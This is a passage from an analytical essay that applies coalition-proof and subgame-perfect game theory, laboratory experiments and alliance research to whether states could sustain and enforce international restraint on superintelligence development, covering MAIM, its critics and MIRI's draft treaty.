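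This experiment is good evidence that people use private talk to coordinate against an outsider, even when they are strangers and have only a few minutes. But the allies always won or lost together, so neither could gain by betraying the other, and the results don't show whether conspirators trust each other. The experiment also can't separate the two tests, because the shared-coin strategy passes both. The X/Y game is more informative on both points, because every player in it has two possible partners and a reason to deceive one of them.

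### The X/Y game under four communication rules

Grandjean and colleagues ran their experiment in Berlin in June 2013 with 210 people, who played the X/Y game for eight rounds in changing groups of three. Some could not communicate. Others sent messages to both partners at once, a separate private message to each partner, or both kinds. A message could state only whether the sender intended to choose X or Y, and it wasn't binding. Players exchanged messages four times in each round before choosing.

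| Communication | People | Choices of X | Told one partner X and the other Y in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 22% | – |
| Public only | 48 | 65% | – |
| Private only | 54 | 21% | 47% |
| Public and private | 54 | 15% | 58% |

The last column counts the final messages before each choice. Anyone who sent such a pair was necessarily misleading one of the two partners. With private messages only, the share rose from 26% in the first round to 54% in the eighth.

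When only public messages were allowed, more than half of the groups reached all-X, and 63% did in the final rounds. After the first round, groups in which everyone announced X reached all-X about 80% of the time. When private messages were possible, no group reached all-X after the second round, even if its members had announced X in every message they sent. In the final rounds, more than 80% of these groups ended at all-Y, the outcome that is coalition-proof when pairs can confer.

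Private talk canceled the benefit of talking in public, but it did not make behavior much worse than in the groups without any communication, which also drifted to all-Y. In the groups with both channels, about 84% of the final public messages promised X, almost the same as the 86% in groups with public messages only. But players with both channels chose X only 15% of the time. If these results carry over to restraint arrangements, public pledges are weak evidence of what the parties will do when some of them can also make private deals.

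The silent groups also show why an outcome that passes a test may still be hard to reach. Without communication, no pair can plan a deviation, so only a lone player could defect from all-X, and that player would lose by doing so. Yet most silent groups never reached all-X, because each player had to guess whether the other two would both choose X. A rule that stops governments from talking could therefore protect an existing restraint arrangement but make a new one harder to set up.

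Players often trusted what others told them even when private channels existed, although on a strict reading of the theory they should have ignored it. In the early rounds, players who had received only X messages chose X about 80% of the time, whichever channels were available. With private channels, more than a third still did so near the end. Others exploited this trust. In the groups with private messages only, when exactly two players had exchanged a message about Y, they left the third alone at X between 50% and 60% of the time in the first five rounds. This fell to about 40% later, as people learned to be suspicious. Inexperienced players are therefore easier to cheat than the coalition-proof test implies, since it assumes that everyone recognizes the deception.

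Grandjean and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Castillo and Leo (2007), in which participants could chat freely in public and in private. Some used the private channel to organise deviations, apparently counting on a partner not to see through the plan. Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that communication made groups more efficient in games where everyone's interests coincide. Nobody could profit from plotting a deviation in these games, so people had no reason to distrust what they heard.

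### What the laboratory leaves untested

The stakes in both main experiments were small. A winner earned at most $15 in matching pennies, and a player in the X/Y game earned at most €16 from the one round that counted. Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A government has more to gain than a student from deceiving a partner, but it also has more to lose if the partner deceives it first, and it can spend months checking before it commits. Nobody in either experiment had to decide whether to punish a deviation, because the rules of the game fixed the payoffs. The results therefore don't test the threat of punishment on which a restraint arrangement depends.

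Moreno and Wooders deliberately kept their players anonymous. If players could recognise each other, breaking a promise might hurt them later, and their agreements would no longer be entirely non-binding. Anonymity also ruled out believable promises of side payments. Governments and large AI firms, by contrast, know whom they are dealing with and expect to deal with them again. They can build trust, pay a partner in instalments or retaliate years later. These ties could make a secret racing group more reliable than a pair of strangers in a laboratory, but they could also help the powers stick to restraint.

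With three players, the simplest conspiracy is a pair, which can be broken up only by one member acting alone. The four-power racing groups in the five-power example are more complicated, because a pair or trio within the group might also break away. Four powers also need more conversations than two to plan together, which creates more chances for a leak or a misunderstanding. Even in matching pennies, where two allies had identical interests and a single choice to agree on, 14% of pairs failed to coordinate at the first attempt. Neither experiment shows how this rate changes as groups grow.

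The players also knew which channels existed. In the groups with private messages, each player knew that the other two might be plotting, and players became more suspicious with experience. An outsider who doesn't know that two rivals have a secret channel has less reason for suspicion and might trust their public pledges for longer.

Experiments with language models could use larger groups and many more repetitions, but they need to test deviations by several agents acting together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents that form groups according to their preferences about whom to join. It counts the result as stable if no single agent would gain by switching groups, which is Nash's standard applied to group membership. It acknowledges that several agents might still gain by moving together, so a high stability rate would not show that the agents can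 resist a joint defection.

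## Checking that the threat would be carried out

The strong and coalition-proof tests both assume that enforcers will do what they announced. In the five-power example so far, striking has not reduced the enforcers' payoffs. Real sabotage would use up secret access to a rival's networks, invite retaliation and perhaps start a war. Once a race has begun, an enforcer may therefore prefer to do nothing. Racers who foresee this have little reason to fear sabotage, even if the arrangement passed both tests.

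### Subgame perfection

Nash equilibrium doesn't detect this problem either. Suppose a strike would leave the striker so much worse off that no power would carry one out. A power considering racing alone must still take the other four strategies as given, so it expects strikes and a payoff of 4. It therefore restrains, no strikes occur, and nobody's payoff includes the loss from striking.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the usual remedy, subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. The five-power game has 30 subgames in which at least one power has raced and at least one other must decide whether to strike. The analyst works backwards, first finding what the enforcers would do in each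 of these subgames and then checking whether anyone would race given those responses.

### What a strike costs

Suppose each strike reduces the striking enforcer's payoff by c. The strike raises the chance of stopping the racers by 0.2, and stopping them saves the enforcer from losing 10, so the expected gain from striking is 2 before subtracting c. If c is below 2, every enforcer strikes and the earlier results still hold. The next table shows what happens to the four enforcers who face a lone racer when c is 3.

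| Enforcers that strike | Chance of stopping the racer | Payoff to each that strikes | Payoff to each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 5 | – |

Each strike gives all four enforcers a benefit of 2, or 8 in total, but the enforcer that strikes bears the whole loss of 3. An enforcer that refuses therefore avoids a loss of 3 and gives up a benefit of 2, whatever the others do. If all four struck, each would get 5, but any one of them would get 6 by leaving the job to the other three. So nobody strikes, and all four get 0.

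An agreement among the enforcers to strike together fails for the same reason as a plot among racers who can betray each other. Each member gains from the joint plan but gains more by deserting it. The coalition-proof test predicts that none of the four enforcers will strike.

The racers can work this out too. A lone racer now expects the whole prize of 100, and two, three or four racers expect 50, 33 or 25 each. Even a power that sees all four others racing would rather join them for 4 than stay out and get nothing. Racing is best whatever the others do, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is a race among all five. Restraint is still a Nash equilibrium at this cost, but the threat behind it no longer deters anyone.

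The enforcers would do better if they could bind themselves to strike. The table below compares the highest cost at which each would choose to strike with the highest cost at which all of them would sign a binding agreement to do so.

| Racers | Enforcers | Highest cost, acting separately | Highest cost, under a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
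| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At a cost of 3, a binding agreement among enforcers would make the threat credible again against up to three racers. But a single enforcer facing four racers would have no one to make an agreement with, so it would still do nothing, and the racers would expect 25 each instead of 16. Each power that joins the race leaves one fewer enforcer to carry out a strike and benefit from it.

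The value of restraint also matters here, because enforcers strike to protect it. If a strike takes 3 from an enforcer's payoff, the enforcer strikes by its own choice only if restraint is worth more than 15 to it. Suppose instead that restraint is worth 16 and a strike takes 4. This arrangement passes the strong test, since not even four racers would gain against enforcers who strike. But each strike is worth only 3.2 to the enforcer, less than the 4 it gives up, so no enforcer would strike, and a lone racer could expect 100.

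These results also depend on each strike adding the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose instead that sabotage works only if at least three powers take part. If exactly three of the four enforcers strike a lone racer, each gets 7 and would get 0 if it dropped out. None drops out, so the threat is credible at any cost below 10. An enforcer is therefore most reliable when it knows that the strike will fail without it. However, the fourth enforcer keeps its full 10 without striking, so the four might argue for a long time over which of them sits out.

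### Applying the coalition test after every history

Bernheim and colleagues extended their test to games played in stages and called the result perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium. Like the original, it builds up from one player, but it also requires that what the agreement prescribes in every later subgame pass the test. Bernheim and Whinston needed this version for problems such as entry deterrence, where an established firm's threat to start a price war is not credible if the firm would rather share the market once a rival has arrived.

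The added condition rules out empty threats. When restraint is worth 16 and a strike costs 4, restraint passes the ordinary coalition-proof test but fails this one, because the prescribed strikes aren't a Nash equilibrium once someone has raced. If a strike costs only 1, the enforcers are willing to act in every subgame, and the perfect and ordinary tests give the same results.

The perfect coalition-proof test can also make a threat more believable than subgame perfection alone does. When sabotage needs three participants, subgame perfection allows two kinds of equilibrium after a lone race. Either three enforcers strike, or none does because a single strike would achieve nothing. But enforcers who can talk would not settle for 0 each when three of them could strike and get 7 each while the fourth gets 10, and none of the three would then back out. The perfect coalition-proof test therefore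 predicts that they strike, so private talk can help enforcers as well as racers.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) uses another standard of credibility. It studies games without a final round in which groups can make binding agreements. Its first version counts a deviation as profitable only if it benefits the group whatever the outsiders do, so even a response the outsiders would never choose can rule a deviation out. Its second version considers only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than before the deviation, which is too strict for judging deterrence. In the five-power example, even a free strike by all four enforcers leaves each with 8, less than the 10 it started with, so the strike wouldn't count. Whether an enforcer strikes depends on how striking compares with doing nothing once the race has begun, which is the comparison used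 in subgame perfection.

### Punishing a group over many rounds

An enforcer that would lose by striking once might still strike if the others could punish it later for refusing. In a repeated game, outsiders can also respond to a joint defection in ways they wouldn't have time for in a single round. Aumann's theorem about repeated games accounts for these responses. The payoffs he called acceptable form a version of the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can profitably upset. The theorem requires only that outsiders be able to stop a coalition from gaining, whether or not they would want to.

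Rubinstein (1980), in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, added that requirement. A supergame is a game that the same players repeat without end, and in a strong perfect equilibrium no coalition can gain by deviating after any history. Rubinstein proved that if players care only about their average payoff in the long run, and coalitions can't randomise together, strong equilibrium and strong perfect equilibrium lead to the same payoffs. A punishment of any finite length has no effect on an infinite average, so carrying it out doesn't lower the punishers' payoffs. He also gave an example in which the two differ, where players compare running totals and a temporary loss still matters to them. Governments care about the losses a strike would bring them this year, so an analyst can't rely on the first result.

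Both Aumann and Rubinstein let a deviating group commit to a plan for the whole future. Ali and Liu's *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2020), since revised as *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2026), assumes instead that a group's members can agree only on what to do now and will decide again in the next round. In what Ali and Liu call a perfect coalitional equilibrium, no group can gain from such an agreement, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

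Their results rule out the simplest punishment, even though it seems enough to deter joint defection among fairly patient powers. Suppose the five powers agree that if anyone races, all of them will race in every later round, which gives each a payoff of 4 per round. A discount factor δ measures their patience, with a payoff in the next round counting δ times as much as the same payoff now. A group of three gains 2 in the round when it defects and loses 6 in each round after that, so the threat deters it if δ is at least 1/4. A group of four gains 6 at first, and the threat deters it if δ is at least 1/2.

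But once the punishment begins, the grand coalition of all five powers can do better by restraining together for a round, which gives them 10 each instead of 4, so the threat isn't credible. Ali and Liu prove that every scheme in which identical players always act alike fails this way, unless the best outcome in which they act alike would survive every coalition in a single round. Restraint would not survive, because groups of three can break it. So no scheme in which the five powers always act alike can sustain restraint, however patient they are.

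A scheme that singles out one member of the group can succeed. Ali and Liu give an example in which three people decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each gets 3 from sharing with her favourite, 2 from sharing with the other and 1 from being alone. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other. So the three agree that if Bella and Carol do so, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on and leave Bella out. Bella would then gain 1 for a month and lose 1 in every later month, so she refuses if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would gain both in that month and afterwards, but she can't start the defection without Bella.

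Ali and Liu call the person in Bella's position a scapegoat. A group needs the consent of all its members, so the others only have to make one member unwilling and can pardon the rest. With patient players, this method can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone against everyone else, provided no two players have identical interests. In the five-power example, a power can always secure 4 by racing, even if the other four race too. Restraint gives it 10, so some scheme of this kind can protect restraint against every group if the powers are patient enough. Ali and Liu also developed a version that ignores a group's deviation if a smaller group would then defect from it. This version supports the same payoffs when players are patient.

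The exception is a group whose members' interests coincide completely. Nobody can punish one member without punishing them all, so the group behaves like a single large player. Two close allies who expect to share every gain and loss, for example, would be hard to split. Even a slight difference in interests makes the method work in theory, but a smaller difference may require more patience.

The theorem applies to AI only if punishment remains possible after a defection. If three powers win a race to superintelligence, they may leave the other two unable to punish anyone. The theorem better fits smaller breaches, such as training runs above an agreed limit, because these leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. The theorem also assumes that everyone sees which powers defected.

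### Secret payments

Partners can protect a scapegoat by paying it. Whether this works depends on whether outsiders can see the payment. Ali and Liu show this with a firm that needs ten units of a good, each worth $1 to it. Either of two suppliers could provide all ten at no cost. In a single round, the firm can make the suppliers compete and keep the full $10. In a repeated game, the three might agree that the firm keeps $4 and each supplier gets $3.

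The firm and one supplier could cut out the other supplier and share the $3 the other would have received. To prevent this, the agreement makes the response depend on how they divide the money, so that one of them loses whatever the division. If the firm gets less than $4, the others ignore the breach, and the firm has lost money. If the firm gets $4 or more, the supplier gets at most $6, and the firm keeps everything in every later round. With δ at 2/3, the supplier's $6 is worth the same as $2 per round, which is less than the $3 per round it gave up.

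If nobody else can see the payment, the response can't depend on it. Suppose the firm keeps everything after any breach. The firm can then hand the supplier the whole $10 in the first round, which is worth about $3.33 per round. The firm gets nothing at first and $10 in each later round, worth about $6.67 per round, so both gain. Ali and Liu prove that changing the punishment doesn't help. When the firm can pay either supplier in secret, the only outcome that survives is the firm keeping everything, as in a single round.

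Their general theorem states that a group able to pay its members secretly can always secure as much in total as a single player who chose all its members' actions. Suppose any four of the five powers can pay one another secretly. The worst the fifth can do to them is race. If three of the four then race and one stays out, they get 3 × 16 + 2 = 50 between them, against 40 under restraint. No threat of future punishment can therefore sustain restraint, however patient the powers are. Groups of three can secure 34 in the same way, against 30 under restraint. If all payments are public, punishment can depend on who paid whom, and patient powers can sustain restraint again.

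In a one-shot race, the enforcers had reason to doubt that a racer would pay them once it had won. Ali and Liu assume that payment is made in the same round as the defection, which favours the conspirators because nobody has to trust a promise. Ali and Liu also assume that the defection is public even when the payments are secret, which favours the enforcers. If the training programme were secret too, the others might not know that there was anything to punish.

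### Forgiving after a breach

Ali and Liu assume that the players can't renegotiate their plan after a breach, but real governments probably would. Suppose one power starts to race and can still stop, and the plan requires the other four to strike, which would subtract 3 from each of their payoffs. If they strike, the racer expects 4 and each enforcer expects 5. If the racer stops and the others don't strike, all five get 10, so they all prefer forgiveness. But a power that expects forgiveness risks nothing by starting to race, because it will either get away with it or end up where it began.

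Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point at which they would all prefer to replace the rest of it. One way to meet this standard is to use a punishment that benefits the punishers. For example, the racer could return to restraint and pay each of the other four a fine of 1. The racer would then have 6, down from 10, and the others would have 11 each, so they would have no reason to waive the fine. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, prove that a renegotiation-proof agreement exists if the players are patient enough and wealthy enough to make such transfers. They use a strict form of the standard, due to Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin. A racer will pay only if refusing would lead to something worse, so a fine still needs a credible strike or other sanction behind it.

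Renegotiation by a smaller group causes a different problem. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025), a preliminary paper, studies repeated games in which insiders negotiate and outsiders only respond to what the insiders promise or threaten. The outsiders have no seat at the next negotiation, so the insiders can drop any promise to them there. If the insiders meet in every round, they have to reward outsiders by paying them directly. Two great powers running a restraint arrangement therefore could not rely on promises of future benefits to get three smaller powers to take part in a costly strike, and would have to pay them at the time.

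### What models of alliances add

Theorists of international politics have studied the enforcers' problem for decades, mostly in military settings. In Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's model of alliances (1994), whoever fails to punish a defector counts as a defector too. This rule would help in the five-power example, where an enforcer gains only 1 by refusing to strike, so even a mild punishment would be enough to make it strike.

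Somebody has to carry out that punishment too. Suppose there are two rounds. In the first, four powers are supposed to strike a racer, and in the second, the others are supposed to strike any power that held back. A strike in the second round lowers the striker's payoff by 3 and brings it no benefit, since the target isn't racing. No later round exists in which to punish a refusal, so nobody strikes in the second round, and a power has no reason to fear holding back in the first. The rule can work only if the players always expect another round, which they can't in a race that somebody might win. The enforcers might also all agree to ignore a refusal, and then nobody would be left to treat them as defectors.

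In the master's thesis *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups*, Melin (2022) examines whether the members of a deterring group would stay in it. Each member promises an amount of retaliation if an outside aggressor attacks. Promising more makes an attack less likely, which benefits every member, but each member bears the burden of its own retaliation if an attack comes anyway. Melin proves that if a group has four or more identical members, some member or smaller group would leave however the burden is divided.

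Applying his formulas to four identical members shows why. The members would lose a total of 5 from an attack, and their combined capacity to retaliate is 0.5 on his scale.

| What the members do | Chance of attack | Expected loss to a member |
|---|---|---|
| All four cooperate | 33% | 0.75 |
| One leaves, the other three still cooperate | 51% | 0.66 for the one that left |
| All four act separately | 88% | 1.13 |

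A member that leaves makes an attack more likely, but it still gains because the other three maintain most of the deterrent and it promises very little force itself. It would stay if it expected its departure to break up the whole group. Melin also finds that one member with far more to lose, or far more capacity to retaliate, can often hold together a group of any size. The model assumes that the aggressor is a single outsider whose behaviour is probabilistic, and that members always retaliate as promised. It therefore explains why states might refuse to join the enforcers, but it doesn't test whether those that joined would act.

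In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) drop the assumption that members always fight. In their model, one state may challenge a status quo that a great power and any number of partners defend, and each defender alone knows how costly war would be for it. Deterrence can then fail because partners leave the fighting to others, or because they doubt that the others will fight. How far the great power dominates its coalition determines which of these problems arises and whether adding partners strengthens or weakens deterrence. Size and capability have opposite effects, so where a more capable coalition would deter better, one with more members deters worse. A great power with more to gain from war deters better, but its partners contribute less.

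In the five-power example, by contrast, an extra enforcer who strikes always helps. The five powers are identical, so the example can't represent a leader so strong that the others are tempted to do nothing. The model by Wolford and colleagues contains only one challenger, so it doesn't cover a partner that leaves the defenders to join the challenge, which is what makes joint defection so damaging in the five-power example. The model also places the great power among the defenders, whereas the strongest AI power might be the one that races.

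Other work casts doubt on adding up the enforcers' separate contributions. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* fits a model to data on international disputes and concludes that a coalition's power isn't the sum of its members' power, because partners compete with each other and leave effort to others. But in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler model enemies who unite against a common threat, and find that distrust makes them commit more resources and rely less on each other's efforts. The weaker partners commit a larger share of what they have than the stronger ones. Rival AI powers might therefore be more determined enforcers than the strike-cost calculation implies, if each feared being vulnerable to the others afterwards.

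That fear has some basis. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. In its model, this is partly due to shifts in power among the winners, and a defeated enemy who is still strong can keep them together. The five-power example ends as soon as the enforcers succeed, and each of them keeps its 10. If they expect to fall out over who has the best surviving AI programme, success is worth less than 10, and they will strike only if they lose less than 2 in the strike.

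## Applying the tests to states

The leading powers have not yet agreed to limit how far anyone may develop AI, so an analyst can apply the tests only to proposals. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when to sabotage a dangerous project. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, adds agreed limits, inspections and a right to attack violators.

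For either proposal, the analyst can ask, in order, whether the other states could still stop a group that could plausibly race together, whether every member would gain, whether the members would keep to their joint plan, and whether the enforcers would act. A group is dangerous if all its members would gain and would keep to the plan. They are most likely to gain when the other states can't stop them or won't try.

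### What MAIM's critics change in the game

The basic five-power example assumes that enforcers always notice a race in time, that each strike adds 20 percentage points to the chance of stopping it, and that they lose nothing by striking. Critics of MAIM dispute all three assumptions.

David Abecassis, giving his own views in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), checks the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rivals must have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened damage must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and its leaders must act on what they stand to gain or lose.

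Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on red lines. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a state can approach the line through ordinary progress, in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), add that states could hide a project underground or spread it across many sites.

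In the five-power example, deterrence is very sensitive to the probability v that the enforcers notice a lone racer in time. They stop the racer with probability 0.8v, so its expected payoff is 100 − 96v. Restraint gives it 10, so the threat deters it only if v is at least about 94%.

Under MAIM, states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make them more likely to notice defection. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because the threat only works if states can already tell when to carry it out. They could instead threaten other targets, including ones unconnected with AI, but that would be a much more dangerous policy.

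Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. They also argue that poor visibility would push states towards early or mistaken attacks with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't make the enforcers any more likely to notice a hidden project.

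Sabotage may also fail. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version of the model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. In the five-power example, if each strike added 18 points instead of 20, a power would expect 13.6 from racing alone and would no longer choose restraint.

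Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it halts or its rivals sabotage it, so even a credible threat gives it little reason to halt. In the five-power example, however, failure is worse than restraint, because a racer that fails gets −20 while restraint is worth 10. If failure were also worth 10, a lone racer would expect 28. The threat deters a lone racer only if failure is worth −12.5 or less.

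Abecassis infers that the threat would have to include attacks on targets other than AI projects, which makes escalation more likely. But he notes that leaders often dislike risk. A government that would lose a huge investment if it failed might refuse a gamble that looks attractive on average, and the example leaves out this aversion to risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state has to spend money protecting its project, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores the warnings, others learn how hostile its intentions are. An arrangement that only slows a race may well be worth having, but it would still fail both tests.

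The last group of criticisms concerns escalation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think both might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

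An enforcer in the five-power example gains 2 from a strike, before subtracting the losses from carrying it out. A 5% chance of retaliation that did 50 points of damage would mean an average loss of 2.5, so the enforcer wouldn't strike. States do have options with smaller downsides. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and governments may come to see sabotage as self-defence once they understand what a rival's superintelligence could do to them.

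### Unequal powers

The five powers in the example are identical, but real states aren't. Suppose that two leading powers can each contribute 23 percentage points to stopping a race and three middle powers can contribute 18 points each. The total is still 100, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Racing group | Chance that the others stop it | Payoff to each racer |
|---|---|---|
| One middle power | 82% | 1.6 |
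| One leading power | 77% | 7.6 |
| One leading and one middle power | 59% | 8.7 |
| Three middle powers | 46% | 8.8 |
| One leading and two middle powers | 41% | 11.5 |
| Two leading powers | 54% | 12.2 |

When the powers were identical, no pair could gain by racing. Now the two leading powers can, although three middle powers together can't. A leading power also gains if it recruits two middle powers. No member of either group that gains would return to restraint, since it would then get less than 8.

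The gap between leading and middle powers is small in this version and probably much larger in reality. If a leading power had more than 25 of the 100 points, it would gain by racing alone, so the arrangement would fail even without a coalition.

### Four possible groups

The United States and its allies would be hard to stop as a group. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. Most leading producers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so China couldn't cut off the group's supply without threatening Taiwan or coercing an American ally. China would have to rely on theft, cyberattacks or missiles against a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

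The allies' gains are less certain. Washington would probably control the finished system, and its partners would depend on promises to share it. A recent American rule gives some idea of how Washington treats access to computing power. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from November 2026 exporters need a licence to ship certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese firms from using the chips remotely, and America's closest allies might get better terms. Without better terms, they would have little reason to join. Allies that joined could also leave later by withholding equipment or telling China what they knew, but few could continue the race without American help.

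**China with partners.** Russia is the obvious partner. Hendrycks and Khoja describe its AI programme as weak, so Russia would mainly contribute territory, energy and a nuclear arsenal that discourages attack. The other states would have a better chance of stopping this group because they control most of the advanced chip supply. They have shown they will use this control, and a licence rule is much less likely to start a war than a strike on a data centre. But China's government objects to such rules, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the latest one.

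Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, though an American race could change that. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might consider preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. A partnership with China would give Russia an alternative, but only if Russia trusted China to share the result.

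If the two leading powers defected together, no one else could easily stop them. The remaining enforcers would have to attack two nuclear superpowers at once, or persuade the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines to stop supplying both. In the game with unequal powers, these two are also the smallest group that could gain by defecting.

The United States and China could defect jointly without sharing a laboratory if each ran its own project and stopped objecting to the other's. If each had an even chance of winning the whole prize, its expected share would be the same as if they had agreed to split it. But each would have a strong reason to sabotage the other. If they did, each would face almost as many enforcers as a country racing alone, and the advantage of defecting together would disappear. This is what usually happened in Abecassis's tabletop exercises. He also doubts that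 either country would accept being second. The two countries are therefore the coalition least likely to hold together, although they would be the most dangerous one if they did.

A bloc of middle powers would start well behind and would probably need chips that others control. The leading powers could restrict its supplies without a military attack, so their threat against the bloc is more credible than their threats against each other. Some members might still want a common project for protection or bargaining power. With more governments involved, the bloc's plans would also be harder to keep secret.

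Middle powers matter more as hosts or suppliers for a leading power. The American rule suggests that Washington already regards data centres in third countries as a way round its restrictions.

| Group | Could the others stop it? | Would every member gain? | Would the partners hold together? | Would the enforcers act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States with allies | Doubtful: evidence on chips and China's lag, judgement on sabotage | Depends on sharing: judgement | Probably, if allies get a share: judgement | Doubtful: judgement |
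| China with partners | More likely: evidence on chips, judgement on sabotage | Unclear: judgement | Unclear: judgement | Yes for export controls: evidence. Doubtful for strikes: judgement |
| United States and China | Probably not: evidence on others' lag, judgement on sabotage | Possibly: judgement | Probably not: judgement, with slight support from exercises | Doubtful: judgement |
| Middle powers | Probably: evidence on chips and lag, judgement on sabotage | Doubtful: judgement | Doubtful: judgement | Probably, by restricting supplies: some evidence |

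The evidence is best on which states have chips and which are ahead. How partners would treat each other is almost entirely a matter of judgement, so it helps to look at how earlier partners behaved.

### Whether partners have held together before

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. Soviet Russia, which was not a party to the treaty, secretly let the German army run a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing chemical weapons during the 1920s. Germany could train crews and test equipment far from Allied inspectors, and the Soviets got German technology and training for their own officers.

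The cooperation continued after the *Manchester Guardian* reported on it in December 1926 and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced it in the German parliament. The Allies had the means to respond, since France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations three years earlier. But they withdrew their military inspectors in January 1927, and the tank school began training after that. The partners closed the sites in 1933, after Hitler came to power, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

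This partnership would have passed the coalition-proof test for about a decade, despite the two governments' deep ideological hostility. Each side received something useful every year, and there was no single prize to divide at the end. A country that hosts another's data centres in return for chips would be in a similar position. A joint bid for superintelligence would strain the partners more, because most of the reward would come at the end, when one of them might be able to take everything. The later war did not help the states that had relied on the Versailles limits, since Germany had already rearmed by then.

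In 12 of the 26 war-winning coalitions mentioned earlier, members went on to fight each other. The data in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* support its model's prediction that the winners are more likely to stay at peace when the defeated enemy remains strong. If the same holds for AI, members of a racing group would be more likely to turn on each other once the group had left its rivals helpless.

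Partners who expect this have less to gain from racing. Suppose a war among the winners has a 12-in-26 chance and would destroy half of the prize of 100. The expected value of the prize is then about 77. In the original example with identical powers, three racers would expect 7.4 each and would prefer restraint, but four would expect 11.4 each and would still race.

The comparison is rough, though. The count includes only coalitions that won, so it can't show how many fell apart before victory, which is what the coalition-proof test is mainly about. It also treats a coalition as broken if any two members fought, even if the rest stayed at peace, and it leaves out betrayals short of war. Wartime allies usually face immediate danger from a known enemy, which gives them a reason to stay together that secret racers may lack. And the winners of a war can divide territory, whereas one partner in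 an AI project might copy the model and leave.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. States would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

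These limits answer some criticisms of MAIM by setting the red line long before automated AI research and tying it to things that inspectors can count. Parties that find credible evidence of a violation may take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions and other measures. All parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the treaty's requirements. If states believed that promise, an enforcer would have less reason to fear retaliation for a strike.

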